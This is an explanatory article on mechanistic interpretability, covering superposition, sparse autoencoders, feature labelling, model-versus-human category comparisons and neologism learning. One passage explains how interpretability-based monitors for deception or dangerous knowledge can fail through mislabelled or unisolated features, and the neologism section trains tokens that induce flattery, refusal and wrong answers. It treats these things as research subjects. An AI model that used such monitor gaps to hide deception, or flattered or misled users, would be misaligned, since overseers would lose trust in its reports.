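# Language model features and human concepts: why they can differ, and why complex features are hard to find

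## What a feature is, how it gets a name, and two ways the name can fail

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. The model makes each prediction through a long series of arithmetic steps. Training, not a programmer, sets the numbers in those steps, and developers mostly do not know what the intermediate results represent. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. Researchers look for the variables a model computes and uses, which they call features, and give each one a short description, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge" or "Arabic text".

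Those descriptions draw on human concepts, the categories people already use. A model may not sort text into the same categories, and present methods may not separate one of its features from the rest well enough to describe it. Whether either problem arises depends on how the model stores information.

### Activations, neurons and directions

Current language models process text in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for every token. A list of D numbers is also a point in a space of D dimensions, or an arrow from the origin to that point, so much of the field's vocabulary is geometric. Many layers contain a feed-forward block, or MLP. Each hidden unit in this block is called a neuron and outputs one number.

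Most neurons do not stand for a single feature. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a small language model with 512 neurons and found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and knowing that it is active tells them little about the text.

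A feature can instead lie along a direction, a line in activation space that may involve many neurons. The dot product measures how far an activation reaches along a direction. It multiplies each number in the activation by the matching number in the direction, then adds the products to get a single number. A neuron is the special case of a direction with a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. The best-known evidence for meaningful directions comes from word vectors, the lists of numbers that stand for words. The vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen", as if gender and royalty each had a direction.

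The definition of a feature is less settled than the geometry. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three. "Any function of the input" is too loose, because a mixture of cat and car would count as a feature just as much as cat does. "Any property that people understand" is too narrow, because AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, may well rely on some chemical structure that nobody yet understands. It would also make every feature match a human concept by definition, when whether features match human concepts is what we need to find out. The paper provisionally settles on a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and admits that this is slightly circular.

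### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage and colleagues explain polysemantic neurons by superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap slightly. Their toy model is small enough to work by hand. Let x be a list of three numbers, the strengths of three features. The model squeezes x into a list h of only two numbers and then tries to recover it:

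h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a grid of numbers with two rows and three columns, and each column is the direction of one feature. Wᵀ is the same grid with its rows and columns swapped, so multiplying h by Wᵀ gives the dot product of h with each feature's direction. b is a list of three adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero.

Now b is zero and the three directions are 120 degrees apart, like the corners of an equilateral triangle: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with either of the others.

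| Features present (x) | Stored as (h) | Before ReLU | Recovered (x′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When only one feature is active, the model recovers it perfectly because ReLU removes the interference. When two are active, it recovers each at half strength. When all three are active, they cancel, and the output is the same as if none were active.

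The triangle's advantage depends on how often features occur together. Suppose each of the three features is present in one input in a hundred, independently of the others. Among inputs that contain any feature, about one in a hundred contains two or more, so the triangle fails on about 1% of them. A model that gave two features a dimension each and dropped the third would fail on about a third of those inputs. If each feature were present in half of all inputs, the triangle would have no advantage, because both arrangements would fail on four in seven of the inputs that contain any feature.

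Trained networks behave much as this arithmetic suggests. Elhage and colleagues trained a model to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the model kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs whose members pointed in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the same network never stored more features than it had dimensions. Larger spaces have room for far more features, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Elhage and colleagues thought it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

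The triangle also shows how mixed neurons could arise. The first number in h changes for all three features, while the second rises for feature 2, falls for feature 3 and doesn't change for feature 1. Someone who inspected one number at a time would conclude that the model mixes unrelated things, even though each feature has its own direction.

A neuron can also be mixed without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common kinds of text, A to D, each followed by its own next token. If the neuron turns on only for A, the model predicts perfectly after A and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it turns on for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a lower average loss of ln 2, about 0.69. The model then represents only whether the text is "A or B",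 so no analysis of its activations will recover a feature for A alone.

### The sparse autoencoder

If features lie along overlapping directions, researchers need a way to find those directions from the activations alone. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild the language model's activations from a few active units, called latents, out of a very large set. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a production model of the AI company Anthropic. The method works as follows, in slightly simpler notation than theirs.

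Start with an activation x, a list of D numbers. The encoder computes a strength for each of F latents, where F is much larger than D:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + aᵢ)

Here fᵢ(x) is the strength of latent number i, eᵢ is a list of D learned weights, the dot stands for the dot product, and aᵢ is a learned constant. Because of the ReLU, a latent whose sum comes out negative is simply off. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up directions:

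x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The list dᵢ is the direction that belongs to latent i, b is a learned offset, Σᵢ means "add up over all latents", and x̂ is the reconstruction. Training adjusts all the e, a, d and b so as to lower the loss L:

L = average over x of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖ ]

The bars ‖ ‖ stand for the length of an arrow. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on active latents, and the constant λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, the SAE could use thousands of latents for every token. The penalty includes the factor ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise shrink every fᵢ and lengthen every dᵢ to compensate, which would lower the penalty without reducing the number of active latents.

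Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on activations from the middle of the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. In the largest SAE, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

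Neither term of the loss measures whether a person can understand a latent or whether the language model uses it. This is a good reason to distinguish "latent" from "feature", as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of the field by Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), does. The triangle shows how the two can differ. Suppose features 1 and 2 often occur together. Their joint activation is (0.5, 0.87), an arrow of length 1. Rebuilding it from a latent for feature 1 and a latent for feature 2 requires both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A single latent that points straight at (0.5, 0.87) can rebuild it with a penalty of λ. So training can favour a latent for the pair, although the toy model has no variable for the pair. Lewis Smith's *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024) gives a larger example. A model might store three colours and three shapes as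 six separate variables, and a big enough SAE might still learn nine latents, one for every coloured shape.

### How a latent gets its label

At this stage a latent is only a number in a list, and somebody has to say what it responds to. Researchers run the model over a large body of text and record where each latent is active. They pick out passages that activate it, often the ones that do so most strongly, and ask a person or a language model to summarise what the passages have in common, which becomes the label. Paulo and Belrose (2025) describe this method, now standard for latents, in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*. The automated form of the procedure dates from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), in which GPT-4 wrote and scored a description of every neuron in the older model GPT-2.

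Next comes a test. In simulation scoring, a language model reads only the label and predicts, token by token, how active the latent will be on other text. The score is the correlation between prediction and fact:

r = Σₜ (aₜ − ā)(pₜ − p̄) / √[ Σₜ (aₜ − ā)² × Σₜ (pₜ − p̄)² ]

Here aₜ is the latent's real strength on token t, pₜ is its predicted strength, and ā and p̄ are their averages. A perfect prediction scores 1 and a useless one about 0. Multiplying all the predictions by ten would not change r, so a label has to predict how strong the latent is on each token relative to other tokens, not its actual values.

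Simulation takes a lot of compute, so researchers often use yes-or-no questions instead. In detection, the scoring model predicts whether a passage activates the latent anywhere. In fuzzing, it is given a passage with certain tokens highlighted and predicts whether those are the ones that activate the latent. All of these scores can be disputed. Labels can fit little beyond the strongest examples, and Chen (2026) found in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* that simple rules that don't use the label can score highly.

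Paulo and Belrose question a more basic assumption, that an understandable latent must have a meaning that fits in a short phrase. To test understanding without words, they had a judge look at five passages, four that activate a latent and one that does not, and pick the one that does not. When they acted as judges themselves on 56 latents from a small model, they picked correctly 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. So people can often see that a latent's examples belong together without first saying what they have in common. Conversely, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) argue in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* that being able to label a feature does not show that it matches a concept people use.

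### Some directions, all directions, one meaning each

Smith's essay separates three claims that people often conflate when they describe "features as directions". The weak linear representation hypothesis holds that some or many of the features a network uses are directions in its activation space. The strong linear representation hypothesis holds that all or the vast majority are. The monosemanticity assumption is about what the directions mean. It holds that each direction stands for one thing, which a person can understand by looking at that direction alone.

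The weak hypothesis is well supported. Sharkey and colleagues point to probes (simple classifiers that read a property off the activations), steering (adding a direction to the activations and watching the output change as expected) and the many SAE latents that look interpretable. Their review also cites work showing that the strong hypothesis is false for some models. In a later comment on the essay, Smith said that "is wrong" would have made a better title than "could be wrong".

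Even if the strong hypothesis were true, the monosemanticity assumption could still fail. Smith's example is the counter in a for loop, the variable that tracks how many times a program has repeated a step. A network might repeat some internal step while processing a passage and store the count along one direction. If every other variable in the network also has a direction, both forms of the linear hypothesis hold. But someone using the labelling procedure might find that the passages with the highest counts are a recipe, a contract and a page of code, which have nothing in common except that the network repeated the step many times on each. That person would find no label, or would invent one. The direction has a definite function, but only somebody who understood the network's whole procedure could say what it is. Smith does not claim to have found such a counter in a language model, but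 argues that nothing rules one out unless a model's internal computation is always shallow, which would itself be a very strong claim.

Conversely, every variable in a network might have a plain meaning even if the network stored some of them in a more complicated form than a direction. "One meaning" is also hard to define, even for everyday words. If a model has one direction for dogs and another for greyhounds, it is not obvious which is the simple concept.

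These distinctions matter because some research plans depend on all the claims being true. If every feature is a direction and every direction has one graspable meaning, then a long enough catalogue of labelled directions completely describes the model. One proposal for AI safety is to build that catalogue and check each entry for danger. The weak hypothesis, which has good evidence behind it, supports searching for particular features but not treating the catalogue as complete.

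### Concept mismatch and complexity

Such a catalogue faces two problems. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024), a survey of open problems, describes the first as concept mismatch, the lack of any guarantee that a model relies on features or reasoning that "translate well to human-comprehensible concepts". Anwar and colleagues worry most about domains where AI systems outperform people, because the systems appear to use features there that people do not know. Mismatch is a particular problem for methods that start with a human concept, collect labelled examples of it and look for where the model represents it, because they cannot find a concept nobody thought to look for. SAEs have the advantage of starting from the activations, but their features are still labelled in human vocabulary.

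Sharkey and colleagues collect cases in which networks do a task differently from people. One small network learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 is 2. People might do such sums with ordinary carrying, but the network had learned a method built on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as waves, and researchers understood it only in retrospect. Some image classifiers identified fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. The fish case is more worrying for labelling. A researcher who collected the pictures that most strongly activated such a classifier would see a fish in every one and label them "fish", and the label would score well as long as the test pictures also showed anglers holding their fish. Neither example involves a large language model, so they show that mismatches happen but not how common they are in the models people use.

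Some researchers have begun to look for mismatch directly. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) define one form of it, in which a concept missing from the human list creates relationships among the listed concepts that cannot be made consistent using the list alone. They compared models trained on human concepts with representations that other models had learned without those concepts. They could detect the contradiction when they measured similarity in terms of the task, but not when they used ordinary distances between the representations.

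The other problem is complexity. A feature may depend on so many conditions, or be so entangled with others, that no current method isolates it, whether or not people have a word for it. One sign of this is how much SAEs leave out. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE of 16 million latents, the model's predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Much of the reconstruction error can be predicted from the activation itself, so it isn't just noise. A larger SAE would miss less, but in the limit it would have one latent for each data point, which would explain nothing.

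The two problems can look alike. If an SAE has no latent for a concept, the model may not use that concept, which is mismatch. Or the model may use it, and the SAE may have missed it because it was too small or was trained on the wrong text. Sharkey and colleagues describe a case caused by the training text. SAEs trained on general text had no good latent for refusing harmful requests, but SAEs trained on chat conversations did. A researcher who looked only at the general-text SAEs might have wrongly concluded that the model did not use refusal as a category.

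These difficulties matter in practice to anyone searching a model for deception or harmful knowledge. One reason OpenAI gave for looking inside models is that their outputs may not show whether they are being deceptive. Templeton and colleagues did find latents with labels such as lying, power-seeking and dangerous content, including the making of bioweapons, but they warned against reading much into them, since knowing about lies is different from telling them. A label may also fail to match what its latent tracks. If a latent labelled "deception" tracks stories about deceivers, a monitor built on it would flag novels and could miss the model misleading a user. A search can also miss a complex feature. If what a model knows about making a pathogen is in a feature that no latent isolates, a search through the labels will find nothing, just as it would if the model lacked that knowledge.

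## Comparing a model's groupings with categories measured in people

Researchers can compare a model's categories with people's by using ratings that cognitive psychologists have collected since the 1970s. The psychologists ask volunteers to rate, for example, how typical a chair is of furniture or a robin is of birds. The ratings show which items people put in a category and which ones they consider typical of it. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, digitised the data from three of these classic studies and compared it with the groupings of more than 40 language models.

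### Broad categories

Eleanor Rosch ran two of the studies, one with 48 items in eight categories (1973) and one with 552 items in ten (1975). Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg ran the third, with 449 items in 18 categories (1978). The three studies have 1,049 items in total. Shani and colleagues count 34 categories, although the figures for the three studies add up to 36.

The models have between 300 million and 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Most are decoders, the kind used in chatbots. A few are encoders such as BERT, an older kind that represents text rather than continuing it. Shani and colleagues also included Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word one fixed vector. The comparison requires access to a model's internal numbers, so it excludes closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

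For each item, they took the static vector that the model's input layer assigns to the word alone, and the activations that later layers compute when the word appears in a neutral sentence ("This is a ..."). They then grouped the vectors with k-means, setting K, the number of groups, to the number of human categories. The algorithm starts with K centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

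To compare the resulting clusters with the human categories, they used adjusted mutual information (AMI):

AMI = (I − E) / (M − E)

Here I is how much you can infer about one grouping from the other, E is the amount expected from random groupings with clusters of the same sizes, and M is the maximum possible. Identical groupings score 1 and chance agreement scores about 0. Shani and colleagues report an average of about 0.45 for static vectors and about 0.55 for each model's best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, which matched or beat models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe did about as well as modern models at their best, so a system can learn much of the difference between birds and furniture from simple statistics about which words occur together.

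The strength of the agreement is less clear. A table in the paper's appendix gives static scores by model and data set, and none is above 0.29. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the largest models compared, scores below 0.04 on all three data sets. These scores are hard to reconcile with an average of 0.45.

### Typical and untypical members

People consider some members of a category more typical than others. A robin, for example, is a more typical bird than a penguin. To look for this in the models, Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity (how closely two vectors point the same way) between each item and the name of its category. They compared the order of the items, ranked by similarity, with the order people gave, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for the same order and about 0 for no relation.

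The agreement was weak, with most decoders scoring below 0.15. BERT-large reached 0.38 on the smallest data set and about 0.25 on the other two, while Word2Vec scored between 0.35 and 0.44. The layers that best separated categories tended to be worse at typicality. On the smallest data set, BERT-large's score fell from 0.38 in its static vectors to −0.12 in its best layer for grouping.

I would be careful about reading this as proof that models lack typicality.

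The paper's text describes similarity to the category's name, but its table captions describe similarity to the centre of a cluster, which is a different test. Both tests use a single overall distance, which would barely reflect typicality if a model stored it along one direction among thousands.

### Compression against meaning

Shani and colleagues also asked how efficient the groupings are. A grouping saves information by treating different items alike, but it loses meaning if the items in a group are very different. Their measure, L, adds up the two costs, so lower is better:

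L = I(X; C) + β D

I(X; C) = log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n꜀ log₂ n꜀

D = (1/N) Σ ‖xᵢ − m꜀‖²

N is the number of items and n꜀ is the number in group c. The complexity, I(X; C), is the average number of bits you learn about which item it is from being told its group. The distortion, D, is the average squared distance between an item's vector xᵢ and the centre m꜀ of its group. The constant β sets how much distortion counts, and Shani and colleagues set it to 1.

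Another example has six animals whose vectors have one number each: robin 0, sparrow 1, penguin 5, trout 6, salmon 7 and cod 8. People would separate the birds from the fish, which gives centres of 2 and 7, squared distances of 4, 1, 9, 1, 0 and 1, and a D of 16/6, or 2.67. Both groups have three members, so the complexity is log₂ 6 − log₂ 3, or 1 bit. Moving the penguin in with the fish puts the centres at 0.5 and 6.5 and reduces D to 5.5/6, or 0.92. The complexity falls slightly, to 2.58 − (2 × 1 + 4 × 2)/6, or 0.92 bits.

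| Grouping | Complexity | Distortion | L (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, sparrow, penguin / trout, salmon, cod | 1.00 | 2.67 | 3.67 |
| Robin, sparrow / penguin, trout, salmon, cod | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.83 |
| Six groups of one | 2.58 | 0 | 2.58 |
| One group of six | 0 | 8.92 | 8.92 |

The grouping that puts a penguin among the fish has a much lower L. In the real data, the models' clusters also had lower L than the human categories at every number of clusters tested. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress aggressively, while people keep categories that look inefficient but preserve the detail needed for flexible reasoning.

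The result doesn't support that much. K-means works by reducing D, and with two clusters it would choose the penguin-and-fish grouping in the example. The human categories came from people, but L is calculated from the model's distances, so the categories could look inefficient even if they were perfectly efficient by people's own sense of what is similar. The grouping with the lowest L also depends on the scale of the vectors. If all six positions were a tenth as large, D would shrink to a hundredth, and putting everything in one group would have the lowest L. The comparison does show that human categories are not the tightest clusters in the models' vectors. A low L also doesn't seem to make a model more capable. Across 13 models, Shani and colleagues found no significant correlation between L and scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

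Imel and Zaslavsky (2026), in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, reach a different conclusion about people. They use the information bottleneck, which measures how well a grouping preserves information about something else that matters, and find that human category systems are close to optimal and cover a wide range of trade-offs between simplicity and preserved information. When language models repeatedly reorganised random categories, the categories also became more efficient, but only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the human range, while the other models settled on simpler systems. Shani and colleagues had no such outside variable, so they used the spread within each group instead.

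### Abstract words

Most items in the classic studies are things people can see or touch. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) studied abstract words such as "justice" and "theory" instead. They asked 21 models to read a word and list the properties, situations or associations that come to mind, a task psychologists had given to people.

Chlapanis and colleagues' main experiment used 293 nouns, with four properties per noun and ten runs per model. Each property was placed in one of four classes. For the noun "sympathy", the instructions give "hug" as an example of a sensory or motor property, "joy" as an internal state, "friends" as a social property and "sun" as a verbal association. Internal states made up 32.5% of people's answers, but only 13.5% of GPT-5.4's and 7.6% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Verbal associations made up 26% of people's answers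 and 45% to 48% of those from the three leading models they examined most closely.

They also checked whether models gave each kind of property to the same words as people did. The best model's correlation with people was 0.38, whereas the estimated correlation between two groups of people was 0.97. In a second experiment, with 235 abstract words and different classes, the corresponding figures were 0.37 and 0.92. Larger models did no better, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

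The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant explains part of the gap. With the same prompt, Qwen3 8B scored 0.45 before that training and 0.36 after it. Using human coders instead of a language model to sort the properties into classes changed the average correlation by only 0.014, so the sorting method explains little of the gap. Asking models for eight or twelve properties didn't close it, and telling them to recall personal experiences widened it.

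Models came much closer to people when they rated words than when they listed properties. The rating task covered 751 nouns, each rated from 1 to 7 on 14 dimensions, such as how strongly the word relates to human emotion. The best model reached 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.87. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models averaged 78% of the human ceiling for ratings and 32% for listing properties. So a model can have information about a human category but make little use of it unless prompted. This means that a difference between what models and people write is weak evidence that the models lack the corresponding feature.

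Chlapanis and colleagues used SAEs to look for such features in two Gemma 3 models, with 4 and 12 billion parameters. They wrote sentences ending in nouns from each class, removed the last word, and recorded which latents were active just before the model would produce it. For most dimensions, the best latent had a correlation between 0.6 and 0.8 with the human ratings, though matches for space, quantity and time were weaker. Steering the smaller model with the best social latent increased social properties by 14.7%, and steering it with the internal-state latent increased internal states by 9.4%.

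Some of these latents were also active on unrelated words, so they matched the human dimensions only imperfectly. Among the latents covered by Neuronpedia, a public SAE viewer, the best match for social ratings had a correlation of only 0.375, and its automatic label was about family and kinship. The best match for motion was labelled as forceful or momentous events. Chlapanis and colleagues treat the SAE results as exploratory because both models come from the same model family.

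### Why models might share human concepts anyway

The simplest reason to expect agreement is that language models learn from text that people wrote. People write about robins and sparrows in similar ways, and representing that similarity helps a model predict their sentences. This would explain why even Word2Vec separates broad categories. If so, the agreement might not extend to subjects that people haven't written about, such as chess strategies that a program discovers by playing itself.

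The natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason that doesn't depend on human text. In *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis*, John Wentworth (2021) proposed building tools to measure which abstractions an environment contains. He claims that the information about a system that matters far away is much simpler than the system itself. For example, a gas has an enormous number of molecules, but its temperature and pressure are enough to describe it for most purposes. He also claims that many kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries, including the ones people use.

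*Natural Latents* (2025) develops this into a theory of when two agents' variables can be translated into each other. (A latent here is an unobserved variable, not a unit of an SAE.) A natural latent must account for the connections between different parts of the data and be recoverable from more than one part. A coin's bias is an example. Once you know it, earlier flips don't help you predict later ones, and you can estimate it from either half of a long series. *Natural Latents* proves that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for its guarantee of translation. It takes experiments to find out whether a particular human word or model feature meets them.

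*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* describes how an image classifier may agree with people about ordinary photographs of apples, while an image optimised to get the highest apple score from the classifier doesn't match the human idea of an apple. Training on several resolutions of each image together made the classifier's concepts much closer to people's. This improvement fits the idea that the right conditions produce human-like abstractions, but the optimised images show that a classifier can agree with people on ordinary examples and still have a different concept.

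In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge toward a shared statistical model of reality, even when some learn from text and others from images. One test uses about a thousand images with captions. For each image-caption pair, researchers find the ten captions nearest to its caption according to a language model and the ten images nearest to its image according to a vision model, then count how many pairs appear on both lists. The overlap grows as language models improve.

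Other similarity scores have proved less reliable. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all pairs of inputs, can be well above zero for unrelated representations and rises with the number of dimensions. Researchers also often report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances to score well by luck. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions, recomputing the best match many times and counting only the similarity above what shuffling produced. This correction lowered the correlation between CKA and language-model ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbours, but not on the overall geometry.

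That conclusion is already in dispute. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) compared minimum spanning trees, which connect all the items using the shortest total length of links. Models increasingly shared these links too, which suggested that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods, although agreement on exact distances was much weaker. But the newest of these tests, *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026), found that about 88% of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour. It also found that the correction for choosing the best layer can itself remove a trend in CKA, whereas the trend kept its direction when fixed layers were compared. Whether models converge in their overall geometry is therefore still open.

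None of these tests includes people, and models could become more similar to one another without becoming more similar to people. Chlapanis and colleagues found that, on abstract words, models were much more similar to one another than to people.

### What a similarity score says about one feature

A score for whole representations can show that two models arrange many inputs in similar ways, but not that they share a particular feature. Suppose two models each store 100 independent features of equal strength along perpendicular directions, and 99 of the features are the same. With enough inputs, their CKA is 0.99, whether the feature they don't share is about punctuation or about deceiving the user. Weak features affect the score even less, because CKA weights each feature by the square of its variance. Neighbour overlap can also miss a difference in a rarely active feature, because such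 a feature changes few lists of neighbours.

A high similarity score may not reflect learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random parameters and 0.612 between trained ones. Much of the similarity can therefore come from the models' shared architecture.

Even a CKA of exactly 1 between two models would not establish what their features mean. Their activations would differ only by a shift, a rotation and a change of scale, so every direction in one model would have a counterpart in the other. But the models might use those directions differently, and, as *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues, similar internal structure is not enough to establish what a representation is about. Both models might also group things differently from people, for example by putting the penguin with the fish.

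## A model's word for brevity, and chess ideas new to grandmasters

Psychologists' ratings only cover categories that people already have names for. Another way to compare concepts is to teach a model a category without naming it, then ask the model what to call it. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did this in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* with Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. They taught it a new word for one-sentence answers, and when they asked it for synonyms, its list included "lack".

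### Training a single word

In a method they call neologism learning, Hewitt and colleagues added a new token to Gemma's vocabulary and trained only its embedding, the static vector that the input layer assigns to a token. The embedding started as a copy of the embedding of a neutral existing word. They took 700 questions from a public collection and followed each with "Give me a ___ answer", with the new token in the blank. A stronger model wrote three single-sentence answers to each question, for a total of 2,100 training examples. Because the rest of the model was frozen, Gemma behaves exactly as before whenever the token is absent.

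Each example also includes a rejected answer, typical of what Gemma would normally write. The training loss falls when the single-sentence answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. This alone would allow both answers to become less probable, as long as the rejected one fell further. The loss therefore has another term, which falls when the single-sentence answer becomes more probable than it was in the original model. No example describes what the token means.

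On 100 new questions, Gemma's answers averaged 42.9 sentences without the token and 1.9 with it. The training answers averaged 1.2.

### "Give me a lack answer"

When asked for ten synonyms, Gemma replied that the token was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and made up a pronunciation. It listed "no", "lack", "absence", "negation", "denial", "un-", "without", "not", "zero" and "void". The researchers at first took "lack" for a negative result, according to *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, a blog post about the project.

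Hewitt and colleagues tested the word anyway by putting it where the new token had been, a check they call plug-in evaluation. If a description captures what the token does, it should change the model's answers in the same way. "Give me a lack answer" shortened Gemma's average answer by 27.1 sentences, from 42.9 to 15.8. The new token's training answers were 41.7 sentences shorter than Gemma's usual ones, so "lack" produced 65% of that reduction. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model that had never encountered the new token, from 37 sentences to 4. They use the term machine-only synonyms for words that look unrelated to people but have a similar effect on the model.

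Gemma also suggested "record" as a synonym, and asking for "a record answer" left the average at 42.8 sentences. So the phrase "Give me a ... answer" doesn't explain the effect by itself, and the word "lack" does have a causal effect. But Hewitt and colleagues tested "lack" in the same phrase they had used to train the token, so the result doesn't show that Gemma connects "lack" with brevity in ordinary text.

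There is also a mundane explanation. "A lack answer" isn't normal English, and a reader trying to make sense of it might well guess that something should be left out. Gemma's reply to a request for a tiramisu recipe fits that guess. After a short opening, it consisted of "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat.", which is terse but more than one sentence. The blog post argues that "lack" describes the token better than "single-sentence" does, because explicitly asking for a single sentence doesn't produce the same clipped tone. This is plausible, but it makes the word less mysterious, since the training answers were terse as well as short and "lack" may reflect that terseness.

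Another explanation is that models read "lack" as a misspelling of "laconic". The paper points out that the two words share no tokens, but a model could still have learned to guess the intended word. Papernotes' *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, a summary of the 2026 conference version, reports that "lack" cut GPT-5's answers from 29 sentences to 5.5 and that GPT-5 sometimes mentioned "laconic". Testing whether the synonym is machine-only would require asking people to write "a lack answer" and measuring the length of their answers.

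The word "lack" also doesn't show that Gemma was missing the human concept. Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma to describe the responses that the token called for, and supplied the first few words of the reply. Gemma wrote that the responses were single, complete sentences. As with the abstract words in the previous section, how human the answer looked depended heavily on the form of the question.

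### Seven concepts

Hewitt and colleagues repeated the procedure for seven kinds of answer, with a separate token for each. They collected synonyms and also asked Gemma twelve open-ended questions about each token. Gemini 2.5 Flash condensed the replies into one long instruction. The percentages below show how much of the gap each method closed between Gemma's usual answers and the training answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the scores out of 10.

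| Kind of answer | Usual → training answers | New token | Long description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 778 → 1,512 words | 36% | 39% | voluminous, 24% |
| Short | 787 → 90 words | 105% | 110% | identical, 58% |
| Single sentence | 42.9 → 1.2 sentences | 98% | 98% | statement, 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 0.3% → 9.0% of words | 103% | 32% | single, 5% |
| Flattery | 1.6 → 8.5 out of 10 | 103% | 100% | unparalleled, 33% |
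| Refusal | 1.3 → 9.1 out of 10 | 95% | 76% | nonfunctional, 44% |
| Wrong answer | 1.3 → 7.6 out of 10 | 103% | 127% | tiny, 24% |

On average, the tokens closed 92% of the gap, the long descriptions 83% and the best synonyms 39%. Teaching the model a new word was therefore much easier than finding a one-word synonym for it. For single-sentence answers, the best synonym was the unsurprising "statement", which worked better than "lack".

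Many of the failed synonyms describe the word each token started from rather than what training added. The tokens for long, short and single-sentence answers started from the embedding of "accurate", and the other four started from "single". For the short-answer token, Gemma gave "exact", "precise", "accurate", "identical" and "corresponding". For the token that made it say "like", it gave "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". "Unrivaled", which the paper lists as a machine-only synonym for flattery, is also close to "single", and people use it as praise.

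Some of the smaller effects may come from the phrasing of the request. Asking for "a comprehensive answer" produced 767 words on average, slightly fewer than the 778 Gemma wrote with no request. "A corresponding answer", which hardly means anything, reduced the length to 569 words. "An exact answer" reduced it to 537, so most of that reduction may have little to do with the meaning of "exact". A fairer baseline would use the same request with a range of unrelated words.

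A different weakness of the long descriptions is that they can pass plug-in evaluation by producing the measured behaviour while misstating the concept. The wrong-answer token's training answers came from a request for factually wrong or fatally flawed answers, but its description calls for a random word or string of characters, with misspellings and no complete sentences. It scored 127% because gibberish is also a wrong answer. The description for "like" is doubtful for another reason. Gemma's replies to the questions were full of the word, and Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini noticed this rather than finding an explanation for it.

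The tokens were also sensitive to wording. For five of them, training on one phrasing closed about 101% of the gap when tested with that phrasing, but 75% across a wider set of phrasings. Longer training on many phrasings raised the wider figure to 96%. A follow-up paper, *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025), found that a model asked about a new token sometimes answers with made-up words, which don't help a person understand what the token means.

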